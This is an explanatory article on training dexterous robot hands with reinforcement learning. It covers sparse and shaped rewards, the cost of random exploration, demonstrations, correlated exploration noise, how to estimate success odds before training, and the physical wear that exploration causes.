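# Sparse rewards, exploration and physical safety in dexterous robots: why random exploration fails and what demonstrations change

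## Goal-only rewards, exploration and demonstrations: the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. After the machine acts, a scoring rule written by an engineer returns a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the machine's behaviour so that later attempts earn more reward. Roboticists have used this method to make robot arms open doors and stack Lego bricks.

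Reinforcement learning can improve a robot's behavior only if some attempts score better than others. If the engineer rewards only the finished job, the robot must finish the job once by accident before it can begin to improve. A robot hand with a couple of dozen joints may never manage that, and while it tries, its motors move its metal parts more or less at random. One remedy is to give the robot recordings of a person doing the task.

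### The ball, the hand and the vocabulary

Most of these ideas are easier to follow with an example. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated five-fingered hand to pick up a ball from a table and carry it to a target, a task they called object relocation. The hand, a model of a real one named ADROIT, has 24 degrees of freedom. A degree of freedom is one independent way a robot can move, usually one joint. The first, middle and ring fingers have four each, the little finger and thumb have five each, and the wrist has two.

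*Adroit Relocate*, the Farama Foundation's documentation for a maintained version of the task, describes a hand with 24 degrees of freedom on an arm that adds six more. An action, the command that the robot gives at one moment, is therefore a list of 30 numbers between −1 and 1, each of which sets the position that one joint should move to. The action space is the set of all such lists, and it is continuous because every entry is a real number.

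The state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as joint angles, joint speeds and the ball's position. A robot rarely has access to the full state, so it works from observations. In this task, an observation consists of 30 joint readings and nine numbers that give the offsets between palm, ball and target, for a total of 39 numbers. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into its next action.

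An episode is one attempt at the task, and the horizon is the maximum number of steps in an episode, 200 by default. A reset before each episode places the robot and the objects in a chosen starting state. The ball starts at a random point on a 30 by 45 cm patch of table and the target at a random point in the air above it, so a policy that always repeats the same movement will usually fail.

### Paying for the goal, or for getting closer to it

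A sparse reward changes only when the robot reaches the goal, or a major step towards it. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, wrote one for a simulated arm that moves blocks, and it fits the ball just as well:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \lVert x_t - g \rVert < 5 \text{ cm} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

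Here $x_t$ is the position of the object at step $t$ and $g$ is the target. The reward is the same for a ball 6 cm from the target as for a ball on the floor.

The robot's aim is to collect a high return, the sum of the rewards from now until the end of the episode at step $T$. Most algorithms weight later rewards less, by a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

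Discounting can make the return for a late success almost the same as the return for a failure. Suppose one episode fails throughout and another gets the ball to the target after 150 steps and keeps it there for the remaining 50. Without a discount, the returns are −200 and −150. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the value that Nair and colleagues used, they are about −49.1 and −47.6.

Goal-only rewards can take other forms. The downloadable relocation task gives 10 for success and −0.1 otherwise. *Support2Sim* (2026), which compares the two kinds of reward on simulated robot tasks, gives a reward of 1 only if the robot has succeeded at the last step. That reward is the same however quickly the robot succeeds, whereas the −1 per step in the formula above favors reaching the goal early.

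A shaped reward adds terms that pay for partial progress. For relocation, the Farama Foundation lists these:

- at every step, minus 0.1 times the distance in metres from the palm to the ball;
- once the ball is more than 4 cm up, plus 1, minus half the distance from palm to target and half the distance from ball to target;
- a bonus of 10 when the ball is within 10 cm of the target, and of 20 when it is within 5 cm.

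Now almost any movement changes the score. A hand that moves towards the ball scores slightly higher than one that moves away, and the algorithm can learn from that difference long before the hand first picks up the ball.

An engineer might give up shaped rewards partly because they take a lot of work to design. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier project that needed five carefully weighted terms just to stack one brick on another. Someone has to choose every weight in the list above, usually by training, looking at the result and trying again. A sparse reward has one threshold, which anybody who knows the task can check.

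A more serious problem is that rewarding partial progress can keep a robot from learning to finish the task. Under the shaped reward, a hand that lifts the ball and holds it still 30 cm from the target earns about +0.7 at every step. Delivering the ball would earn far more, but a policy that has settled into holding it may not learn to do so. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that earns reward for being near a door handle. If the gripper can't turn the handle from where it is, the robot should back off and approach from another angle, but the reward penalises moving away. They warn that if closeness is weighted too heavily, the robot may never discover the right movement.

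*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for training robot hands, describes two cases in which rewards or penalties led to unwanted behavior. In one, engineers applied a rotation penalty from the start of training, and the policy learned only to hold the object still. In the other, the policy is rewarded for following a recorded human motion. Contact tends to knock the object off its recorded path, which lowers the return, so the policy learns not to touch the object.

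Shaping does not have to distort the goal. *Beyond Pixels* (2026), on learning rewards from a few demonstrations, adds $\gamma\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)$ to each reward, where $\phi$ is a function that scores states. For any choice of $\phi$, a policy that is best under the shaped reward is also best under the original one. The added terms cancel along the way, so whatever the robot gains by approaching the ball it loses again by backing off. The relocation reward above does not have this form, since it applies the full distance penalty and height bonus at every step. Even with the guarantee, training may not find the best policy.

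Some direct evidence suggests that goal-only rewards give better results when they work. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-joint arm to bring its fingertip to a target. The arm learned sooner with a shaped reward, but policies trained with a reward of −1 per step until arrival ended up reaching the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and about twice as fast on the hard one. But a two-joint arm finds its target by chance fairly often, and it would be rash to expect the same of a hand with 24 degrees of freedom.

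Goal-only rewards have loopholes too. Under the formula above, a hand that bats the ball through the target region earns a reward of 0 for a few steps without holding the ball there. *DexArena* (Ping, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated tasks for robot hands, closes this loophole in most of its tasks by counting a success only if it lasts for a set number of consecutive steps, from 3 to 40 depending on the task.

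### How returns change a policy

Rajeswaran and colleagues used an algorithm of the policy-gradient family. In these methods the policy gives a probability for every possible action, and the robot draws one at random. After a batch of 200 attempts, each two seconds long, the algorithm estimates the advantage of each action, meaning how much more return followed it than the policy usually gets from that state. It then moves the network's parameters $\theta$ along

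$$g = \text{average of } \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \hat{A}(s,a)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ and $\hat{A}$ is the estimated advantage. In words: actions that did better than usual become more likely and actions that did worse become less likely.

With the sparse reward, if all 200 attempts fail, they all have the same return, and another thousand failures would too. No action did better than usual, so every advantage is zero apart from estimation error, and the policy either stays the same or drifts because of that error.

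Other algorithms also train a critic, a learned estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward that follows an action in a given state. For each step from state $s$ to state $s'$, training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma Q(s', \pi(s'))$, the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the policy's next action. Over many updates, higher estimates spread backwards from the goal, first to states where the ball is about to arrive, then to the states just before those, and eventually perhaps to the moment when the fingers close. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher estimates. But this process has to start from a real success. If every reward in the training data is −1, the estimates end up near −50 for every action when $\gamma = 0.98$, and the policy has no basis for preferring one action over another.

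These algorithms usually draw their training examples from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that holds the state, action, reward and next state for each step. They can reuse each step many times, which is valuable when every step takes robot time. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, the brick-stacking project with the five-term reward, tested the effect of this reuse on a simulated arm that began with a brick already in its gripper. With one update per step of experience, the arm made no visible progress towards stacking the brick in a million steps. With 40 updates per step, the first successful policies appeared after about 200,000 steps. A buffer can also hold steps produced by another controller or a person.

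None of this can rank an action that the robot has never tried, so the robot also needs a way to try new ones. It does this mostly through random exploration, which means finding new behaviour by adding noise to actions, without aiming at anything in particular. Nair and colleagues shifted each command by a random amount of up to 10% of its maximum and, with probability 0.1 at every step, had the robot take a completely random action instead. Policy-gradient methods explore by drawing actions at random from the policy. Random exploration is good at improving a clumsy grasp but much worse at producing the first one. With the sparse reward, Rajeswaran and colleagues found that it never completed the relocation task.

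### Showing the robot instead

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions in which a person or another controller performs the task. The actions have to be the robot's own, so a video of someone picking up a ball is not a demonstration in this sense, because it lacks the joint commands that would make the robot's hand do the same. For the relocation task, Rajeswaran and colleagues had a person control the simulated hand directly, using a virtual-reality headset and a sensor glove, and kept 25 successful recordings.

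The simplest use of such recordings is behaviour cloning: training a policy by supervised learning to repeat the demonstrated actions. The algorithm looks for the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable,

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a)} \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where the sum runs over every recorded pair of state and action. No reward appears anywhere in this. The policy learns what the person did and gets no information about which parts of it mattered.

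In experiments by Rajeswaran and colleagues, the cloned policies usually failed. On a related task with a hammer and a nail, the policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. Still, a policy that often picks up the hammer is a far better starting point for exploration than one that moves at random. When the team continued training the cloned policy with reinforcement learning, using the demonstrations and a sparse reward, it reached 90% success on relocation after the equivalent of 5.77 hours of robot time. Training with a shaped reward and no demonstrations took 98 hours, and training with a sparse reward and no demonstrations never reached 90%.

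Those results are from 2017, and how much the reward still adds to good demonstrations is less clear today. Ping and colleagues gave all their tasks sparse rewards to avoid reward engineering, then added demonstrations because training from images on sparse rewards alone was difficult. Over 30 tasks, the better of their two methods that combine demonstrations with reward succeeded 54.3% of the time on average, compared with 58.0% for a method that only imitates. The methods had unequal computing budgets, so the gap of a few points means little, but the results show no gain comparable to cutting a task from thirty hours to one.

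### In simulation or on the machine

The robot hours in the relocation experiment are simulated, as is normal in the field. *EaDex* (2026), a project that trains robot hands from low-cost demonstrations, works in simulation because exploration on real hardware is expensive. Of the 113 methods Abuelsamen counts, 54 rely on reinforcement learning, mostly in one simulator. Among those of the 54 that state how many copies of the task they run in parallel, the median is 8,192. Work that starts from human demonstrations has grown faster and made up 22 of the 34 papers from 2025.

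In a simulator, resets are instant, the ball's position is available to the millimetre, so checking the 5 cm rule is easy, and nothing breaks. On hardware, Ibarz and colleagues note, a person has to reset the experiments, monitor the machine's condition and keep things safe, and the reward may depend on a camera finding the ball. But simulated motors and contacts differ from real ones, a problem they call the reality gap, and a policy that works well in simulation can fail badly on the robot.

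Real robots can learn from goal-only rewards. Vasan and colleagues trained four different robots from camera images in two to three hours each, with −1 per step as the only reward. All four had to reach something, which a robot will occasionally do by luck. A real hand is less likely to grasp a ball with five fingers and carry it to a point in the air by luck, and it may hit the table many times before it succeeds. Before switching on such a robot, the operator has to ask whether it will ever receive a reward and what it may break before it does.

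## Estimating whether random actions will reach the goal

An engineer can estimate before training how likely a robot is to earn a goal-only reward by chance. The odds depend on how many steps have to go right in a row, how many joints have to be in the right place at once, and how far the random actions move the hand. The engineer can then check the estimate by running an untrained policy.

### Why failures alone teach nothing

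A batch of failures, as noted above, favours no action over any other, and a short derivation shows why. Suppose every episode $\tau$ that the policy can produce has the same return $c$. The average policy-gradient update is then

$$\sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau)\, c\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau) = c\, \nabla_\theta \sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau) = c\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

where $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of the whole episode. The probabilities of all episodes add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the update carries no information about the goal. The value of $c$ drops out, which means that penalising failure more heavily doesn't help either.

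A gradient of zero normally means that no nearby policy is better, but it can also mean that the policy never comes near the reward. The gradient alone is not enough to tell which. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a bound on the gradient for a chain of states where one of four actions leads towards a reward at the far end. If the policy picks that action less than a quarter of the time in every state, then on a sufficiently long chain of $H$ steps the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$. For 600 steps that is less than $10^{-71}$, although the best policy would collect at least 75 more in discounted reward. Single-precision arithmetic rounds a gradient that small to zero. The bound is on the exact gradient, but a robot has to estimate the gradient from the episodes it has tried. If none of them reached the end of the chain, the estimate is zero.

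### The cost of a long task

Take a simpler chain, with two possible actions at every step. One action is correct, and a single mistake ruins the episode. A policy that chooses at random gets 20 steps right with probability $(1/2)^{20}$. If the chance of success is $p$ in every episode, the first success takes $1/p$ episodes on average, which here is $2^{20}$, or about a million. With $A$ actions per step and $H$ steps,

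$$p = A^{-H}, \qquad \text{average number of episodes} = A^{H}$$

At two seconds per episode, a million episodes take 24 days. Ten more steps multiply the wait by 1,024, to 68 years. These are average waits. After $1/p$ attempts, a robot still has a 37% chance of having had no success. Since it learns nothing from failures, its chance of success on the next attempt is the same as on the first.

Osband, Van Roy and colleagues turn this chain into a small game in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017). A boat starts in the top-left corner of a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. At every step it sinks by one row and moves left or right, and it reaches the chest in the bottom-right corner only if it moves right every time. The player has two buttons, and which one means "right" varies from cell to cell. A player who presses buttons at random reaches the chest with probability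 $(1/2)^N$. For $N = 50$, that takes about 1.1 quadrillion episodes on average (the paper's figure of a quintillion is nearly a thousand times too high).

A player who keeps notes needs at most 50 episodes. The player moves right in every cell where the right-hand button is already known and guesses elsewhere, so each episode adds at least one cell to the notes. The game therefore looks impossible only when the player explores at random. Keeping notes works because the boat keeps returning to the same 2,500 cells, but a hand with 24 joints almost never returns to exactly the same state. To handle larger problems, Osband and colleagues draw a random but plausible critic and have the agent follow it, so that the agent acts on one guess for many steps instead of switching at every step. They tested this on toy problems and on balancing a pole on a cart, which are much simpler than controlling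 a hand.

A robot that adds random actions to a bad policy can be even less likely to reach the goal than one that acts entirely at random. In the common epsilon-greedy scheme, the robot usually takes the policy's preferred action but, with probability $\varepsilon$, picks one of the $A$ actions at random. If the preferred action is wrong, the robot picks the correct one with probability $\varepsilon/A$. In *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) prove a guarantee for every task with finitely many actions. In the worst case, this guarantee allows the number of episodes to grow as $(A/\varepsilon)^H$. With two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is $20^H$, compared with $2^H$ for purely random actions.

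The same paper tries to explain why such simple exploration so often works in practice. One reason is that in many tasks the noise leads to much the same states as a good policy would, so the robot doesn't have to get through a long chain of correct actions by chance. Another is that the algorithm can improve in small steps, each time finding a slightly better policy close to the current one. But with a goal-only reward, a policy that gets the ball halfway scores no better than one that never touches it, so there is no slightly better policy to find until the robot has succeeded at least occasionally.

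For the ball task, it makes more sense to count stages than steps when estimating the length of the chain. Using all 200 steps of an episode ($H = 200$) would be far too pessimistic, because a wide range of commands will work at most steps. The task has five stages: the palm reaches the ball, the fingers close around it, and the hand lifts it, carries it and holds it at the target. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given that the earlier ones were completed. If random actions complete each stage one time in ten, they will succeed on average once in 100,000 tries, or once every 56 hours at two seconds a try. If they close the fingers around the ball only one time in a thousand, the average time rises to 231 days.

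### The cost of many joints

Even a single stage of a task can be very unlikely to succeed by chance. Suppose a grasp works only if each of the hand's 24 joints is in the correct half of its range, and a random command places every joint independently. On average, one try in $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, succeeds, which would take 388 days at two seconds a try. A gripper with 4 joints would succeed one time in 16 and need about half a minute.

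More generally, if joint $i$ has to land in a fraction $q_i$ of its range, then

$$p = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

and the answer is extremely sensitive to the fractions. If every joint has to land in the correct tenth of its range, the chance for 24 joints is $10^{-24}$.

This calculation assumes that the joints are independent and that only one combination of halves works. Neither is true of a real hand, and the odds are usually better for it:

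- Some joints hardly matter. A hand can hold a ball with the thumb and two fingers. Ignoring the ring and little fingers leaves 15 joints, and the wait falls from 388 days to 18 hours.
- Many different grasps work. If a thousand combinations of halves held the ball, the wait would be about nine hours.
- Each try contains more than one pose. The hand passes through 200 steps per episode, although successive poses are so alike that they amount to far fewer than 200 separate draws.
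- The ball and the table do part of the work. Fingers that close on a ball stop when they touch it, so the final joint angles needn't be exact.

On the other hand, half of a joint's range is a generous allowance, and a good grasp doesn't help if the hand closes in the air beside the ball. The 388-day figure is best used to illustrate how the odds worsen as the number of joints grows. As a forecast for a particular hand, it could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

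Measurements of human hands suggest that the useful part of the action space is small. In *EigenDEXplore*, Gupta, Lum and colleagues (2026) converted human hand postures into joint angles for several robot hands and looked for patterns of joints moving together. Nine patterns accounted for 90% of the variation in a hand with 22 joints, and six did so in a hand with 12. Independent noise in every joint therefore often produces postures that people seldom adopt.

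### How noise cancels itself

So far, a random command has meant a new draw from the whole range of each joint. Exploration noise is usually smaller, and much of it cancels out. Suppose each command shifts the palm 1 cm left or right at random. The squared distance after 50 steps is the sum of the 50 squared shifts plus the products of all pairs of different shifts. Because the shifts are independent and equally likely to go either way, those products average to zero. The mean squared distance is therefore 50 cm², so the typical distance is $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7 cm, compared with 50 cm if every shift went in the same direction.

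Random actions are even less likely to reach the goal in the relocation task, because the commands set joint positions rather than shifts. Independent noise then produces no drift, only a tremble around the position set by the policy, and the inertia of the fingers smooths out part of this.

Wei, Zuo and Sui (2026), in *Scalable Exploration for High-Dimensional Continuous Control via Value-Guided Flow*, argue that noise also cancels across joints. They consider a flat chain of $n$ equal links with total length $L$ and add independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every joint angle. As $n$ grows, each link shrinks to $L/n$. For small noise, the variance of the tip's position is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of $d_i^2$, where $d_i$ is how far the tip moves per radian of turn at joint $i$. Their proof sets every $d_i$ to one link length, so that

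$$\text{Var(tip)} = n \cdot \sigma^2 \frac{L^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 L^2}{n}$$

With more joints, the same noise moves the tip less and less.

The weak point is the value of $d_i$. It equals one link length only if each angle describes a link's direction relative to the room. A motor in a joint sets the angle between two neighbouring links, and when it turns, everything beyond it swings round. In a straight chain, $d_i$ is then the whole distance from the joint to the tip, and the variance becomes

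$$\text{Var(tip)} = \frac{\sigma^2 L^2}{n^2} \sum_{k=1}^{n} k^2 = \sigma^2 L^2\, \frac{(n+1)(2n+1)}{6n}$$

This grows with $n$, roughly as $n/3$. The variance can't grow forever, since the tip never gets further than $L$ from the base. Noise accumulates along the chain, and the average alignment of two links $k$ joints apart is $e^{-k\sigma^2/2}$. Once the chain is long enough, distant links point in unrelated directions and the variance falls as $1/n$. With noise of 0.3 radians (17 degrees) per joint and a chain that starts out straight, the variance is $0.09L^2$ for one joint and $0.36L^2$ for 24. It peaks at about $0.39L^2$ near 40 joints and falls to $0.10L^2$ at 400. With noise of 0.1 radians, the peak comes at around 380 joints. The $1/n$ result is correct for very long chains, but for chains as short as an arm and a finger, the variance grows with the number of joints.

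A hand is not much like that chain. Its joints form five short fingers side by side on a wrist, and an extra joint in one finger doesn't shorten the links of the others. Random noise easily moves a single fingertip but rarely moves the thumb and fingers towards each other at the same moment. For a hand, the cancellation that matters is between the forces the fingers apply to the ball. If five fingers push with equal force in random directions, the net push is typically $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times that of one finger, compared with 5 times if they all push the same way.

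QFLEX, the remedy that Wei and colleagues propose, performs well despite the doubtful proof. It uses the critic to decide where to explore. It draws an action from an ordinary random policy, then shifts it in 20 small steps, each in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, $Q(s,a)$, fastest. A second neural network learns to reproduce the whole shift, and the simulated body carries out the shifted actions. If the critic is accurate, the shift can't lower the expected return.

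In simulation, QFLEX learned faster than eight other methods on humanoids, an ostrich and muscle-driven models of a human hand and legs, and its lead grew with the number of actuators (motors or muscles). It also learned to walk, run and dance ballet with a 700-muscle model of the whole human body. Replacing its exploration with ordinary noise made learning to walk with that model much slower. Its walking policies used 11% less muscle activation than the best noise-based method with an 80-muscle model and 14% less with the 700-muscle one. Training QFLEX on the 80-muscle task took 53 minutes, compared with 29 and 35 minutes for the two methods that use ordinary noise.

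None of these results shows that QFLEX can find a goal-only reward. In the 700-muscle tasks, the reward at every step depended on how closely the body followed a recorded human movement, so the critic could learn from the start. With a goal-only reward, if the hand has never delivered the ball, the critic's value estimates differ only through error, and moving toward higher estimates does not guide the hand to the goal.

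### Noise that holds together

If independent noise cancels out, an obvious fix is to correlate it over time, so that successive commands push the same way, or across joints, so that several joints move together.

If the palm moves 1 cm per step and the noise keeps its direction for ten steps at a time, 50 steps become five runs of 10 cm, and the typical distance rises from 7 to 22 cm. Engineers classify such noise by colour, according to how its power at frequency $f$ varies in proportion to $1/f^{\beta}$. White noise ($\beta = 0$) is independent at every step, pink noise ($\beta = 1$) drifts somewhat, and red noise ($\beta = 2$) drifts a long way before changing direction.

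The classic case is Mountain Car, in which a simulated car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill and must rock back and forth to build up speed. Reaching the top earns a reward of 100, and every push on the accelerator subtracts a little from the total. Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022), in *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on this task with white noise and with time-correlated noise, in which each step keeps most of the previous step's value. Only the correlated noise solved the task. Before training, random policies with either kind of noise had earned almost the same average return, −30.2 and −30.4, so the average return did not predict which kind would work.

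In most of the tasks in that study, however, policies did worse when the noise covered more of the state space, and the best type and strength of noise varied from task to task. A walking robot that is nearly balanced needs small corrections, and a long push in one direction knocks it over.

Hollenstein, Martius and Piater (2023), in *Colored Noise in PPO*, looked for a sensible default noise for PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. After 20,480 training runs on 16 simulated tasks, the best setting on average was $\beta = 0.5$, between white and pink noise. It was about as good as the best colour on 11 of the 16 tasks, compared with 8 for white noise and 7 for pink. Earlier work had favoured pink noise for algorithms that learn from a replay buffer. White noise was the best choice on six tasks, and red noise was best on one, where a point must find its way through a maze. Moving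 a hand to a distant ball is more like the maze than like balancing, so stronger correlation may be worth trying there, though a delicate grasp may need weaker correlation.

A related method, state-dependent noise, uses a random formula to compute the noise from the robot's current state and keeps that formula for several steps. The noise then changes smoothly as long as the state does. *Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Chiappa, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extended this method to also correlate noise across joints or muscles.

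In a simple model of an elbow, one muscle bends the joint and another straightens it, and the joint's acceleration is proportional to the difference between their activations. If each muscle receives independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the difference has variance $2\sigma^2$, because half of the time both muscles pull harder or both relax, and the effects partly cancel. If the noise instead enters a shared signal that drives the muscles in opposite directions, one pulls harder when the other relaxes. The variance of the difference is then $4\sigma^2$, even though each muscle's noise is as strong as before.

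Their method, Lattice, does this for a whole body by adding noise to the last hidden layer of the policy network. The layer's values $x$ become actions through a matrix of weights, $a = Wx$, so noise in one value moves every muscle that depends on it. If the noise in the hidden layer has covariance $\Sigma_x$ and the actions also receive independent noise with covariance $\Sigma_a$, the total is

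$$\text{Cov}(a) = W \Sigma_x W^\top + \Sigma_a$$

With a simulated hand driven by 39 muscles, Lattice outperformed independent noise at reaching with the fingertips and turning objects. Its policies also used 20 to 60% less energy across the reaching and object tasks. When the task set a separate target for every joint, Lattice did no better and sometimes did worse, presumably because there was no coordination to exploit. The extra computation lengthened training by 20 to 30%.

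But Lattice takes its coordination from the policy's own weights, which are random at the start of training, so it's not obvious that this helps a hand that has never grasped anything. Gupta and colleagues instead extract patterns of joint movement from video of human hands. They split the initial variance equally between noise along these patterns and independent noise in every joint. When they used random patterns with the same spread of variance, the results were worse than with independent noise alone, so correlated noise can do harm if its patterns don't match the way hands move.

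The same study has the best available evidence on how the number of joints affects random exploration. In one experiment, a program planned hand movements by trying random variations in simulation and keeping the best. The table lists how much lower the final tracking error was with the human-derived noise than with independent noise. This error measures how far the hand and object strayed from a reference movement.

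| Robot hand | Joints | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpa | 22 | 25% |
| Wuji | 20 | 31% |
| Allegro | 16 | 22% |
| XHand | 12 | 14% |
| Schunk | 9 | 4% |
| Inspire | 6 | 0.4% |

The benefit nearly disappears below ten joints, as expected from the arithmetic. Results were similar with reinforcement learning. When the only reward was for moving a box along a recorded path, human-derived noise raised the 16-joint hand's accuracy from 0.46 to 0.80, and in a typical run with independent noise the hand never touched the box. When the engineers added rewards for contact and hand motion, along with a virtual controller that guided the object at first, the two kinds of noise performed about equally well in most settings.

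The difference carried over to real hardware. Two policies trained in simulation controlled the 22-joint hand as it used a hammer and other tools. The one trained with human-derived noise completed 82% of the required movements on average, and the one trained with independent noise completed 33%. This compares only one policy of each kind, because each took about a week to train. The policy trained with independent noise typically failed by pinching the tool between the pad of the middle finger and the backs of two other fingers. It had learned this grasp in simulation, where the grasp could earn reward, and kept using it.

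Correlated noise can improve the odds, perhaps by a large factor, but when every attempt in a batch fails, the update still has nothing to do with the goal. Suppose better noise raises the chance of delivering the ball from one in ten million to one in 100,000. A policy-gradient algorithm with batches of 200 attempts will still average only one success every 500 batches. In Rajeswaran and colleagues' experiments, learning from scratch with a sparse reward failed on three of four hand tasks. There is no reason to think that a different colour of noise would have solved all three.

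### Measuring the odds before training

The real odds can differ greatly from the calculated ones, so an engineer should measure them. The test has five steps and takes few resources to run in simulation.

1. Run the untrained policy with the exploration noise, starting states, horizon and success rule that training will use. Uniformly random commands are a different test, and may give a very different answer.
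2. Count successes, and watch recordings of them to catch any that only exploit a loophole in the success rule.
3. Count the milestones as well: how often the palm reaches the ball, how often the fingers touch it, how often the ball leaves the table.
4. If there are successes, divide by the number of tries to estimate $p$, then multiply by the batch size to find how many successes the algorithm will see per update.
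5. If there are none, work out how large $p$ could still be.

For the last step, note that $n$ independent tries all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a count of zero is the one for which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 failures, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.3%. Learning might well start at a rate of 0.3%, because a batch of 200 attempts would have a 45% chance of containing at least one success. After 100,000 failures, the limit falls to 0.003%, and at that rate a batch of 200 would contain a success less than once in 160 updates.

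Seeing no successes doesn't prove that the success rate is zero, so the number of tries should depend on the training budget. For a plan of $N$ training episodes, ruling out more than one expected success from the untrained policy takes about $3N$ failures. On a physical robot, that would take three times as long as the training itself, but in simulation it is often practical. With 8,192 copies of the task running in parallel, which is typical of current work, the 16.8 million tries that would take a single hand 388 days need only 68 minutes of simulated time per copy. This is one reason learning from scratch can succeed in simulation with hands that would make no progress on a laboratory bench. Longer chains remain impractical even in simulation, since a task with a $10^{-12}$ chance of success per try would still need almost eight years of simulated time on all 8,192 copies.

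The milestones show which steps random actions rarely complete. Suppose that in 100,000 tries the fingers touch the ball 2,000 times, lift it 4 times and never deliver it. The chance of touching the ball is then about one in 50, and the chance of lifting it after a touch is about one in 500. Four lifts are too few to estimate the chance of carrying the ball to the target, because four failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 53% per lift. The grasp needs help, which the engineer can provide with a shaped reward, episodes that start with the hand already around the ball, or demonstrations.

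A few successes also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the engineer counts ten, the true rate could plausibly be half or nearly double the estimate. The estimate applies only to the untrained policy. A policy that drifts during a long run of failures may explore less than it did at the start, so the count is worth repeating partway through training.

On a physical hand, 1,000 tries take 33 minutes of movement, plus the time someone spends putting the ball back. On any try, an untrained policy could drive the hand's fingers into the table.

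## Limiting physical harm while the robot explores

A robot finger will probably survive hitting the table once, but during exploration it may hit the table thousands of times. Noisy commands also strain gears and tendons, even when the hand touches nothing. Motors can overheat, and fingers can jam against each other. The hand may drop or crush the object, and the arm carrying the hand can injure someone nearby.

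### How exploration damages a hand

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Suppose a joint's position command carries independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ at every step, and each step lasts $\Delta t$. Jerk depends on four successive commands, with weights 1, −3, 3 and −1, so the typical commanded jerk is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2 + 3^2 + 1^2}\;\sigma}{\Delta t^3} \approx \frac{4.5\,\sigma}{\Delta t^3}$$

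When independent noise is added to a robot's position commands at each step, halving the step length makes the commanded jerk eight times as large. Motors can't follow such commands. They push hard one way and then the other, straining the gears or tendons. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports trouble with independent noise on three real robots and concludes that it is unusable in practice on one of them, a tendon-driven robot called David.

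Correlated noise is gentler on the robot than noise drawn independently at each step. If each step keeps 90% of the previous step's noise and the overall strength stays the same, the typical jerk falls by a factor of four. *Fade to... Red?* (2026) found that red noise gave smoother motion during training than the state-dependent noise proposed in 2020, and that policies learned considerably faster with it. Correlated noise protects the robot only while it explores, because the finished policy runs without noise and can still be jerky.

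Contact is dangerous because hands and tables are stiff. Suppose a part of mass $m$ hits a surface at speed $v$, and the contact acts like a spring of stiffness $k$. The energy of motion all goes into the spring, so $\tfrac12 mv^2 = \tfrac12 kx^2$, and the peak force is

$$F = kx = v\sqrt{mk}$$

A 100-gram finger moving at 1 m/s, with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, hits with a force of 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kg. A pad one hundredth as stiff would cut the force to 10 newtons. In the relocation task, the commands set joint positions, so if the commanded position is below the tabletop, the motor keeps pushing after the impact.

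A motor that pushes without moving heats up, and even light work can overheat it. *LEAP Hand* (2023) compared its low-cost hand with the Allegro Hand, a commercial model, by having each raise and lower a 25-gram toy for an hour. The Allegro Hand began to fail after 15 minutes and then missed one grasp in three because its motors had overheated. That result comes from the designers of a rival hand, but *DeXtreme* (2022) also describes the Allegro Hand as fragile. Its ribbon cables broke or burned, even though the team had trained the policy entirely in simulation and filtered its commands to keep the motion gentle.

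Other hands wear out too. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026), the LEAP Hand's fingers worked loose with repeated use until the team added a reinforced base. For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), the researchers and the maker of the Shadow Hand redesigned parts that kept breaking. The wrist tendon then lasted more than three times as long, and the finger tendons lasted five to ten times as long. These hands were running trained policies or fixed movements, and random exploration would presumably wear them out faster.

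Dropping an object may break it and usually ends the attempt. *LAMP* (2026), a study of learning on a real hand, notes that once an object tips over or falls, the hand can rarely recover it within the episode. When the team applied exploration noise directly to the finger joints, final success was 15% on one task and zero on the other three. One of those three was opening a drawer, which the cloned policy had done successfully 20% of the time before the extra training.

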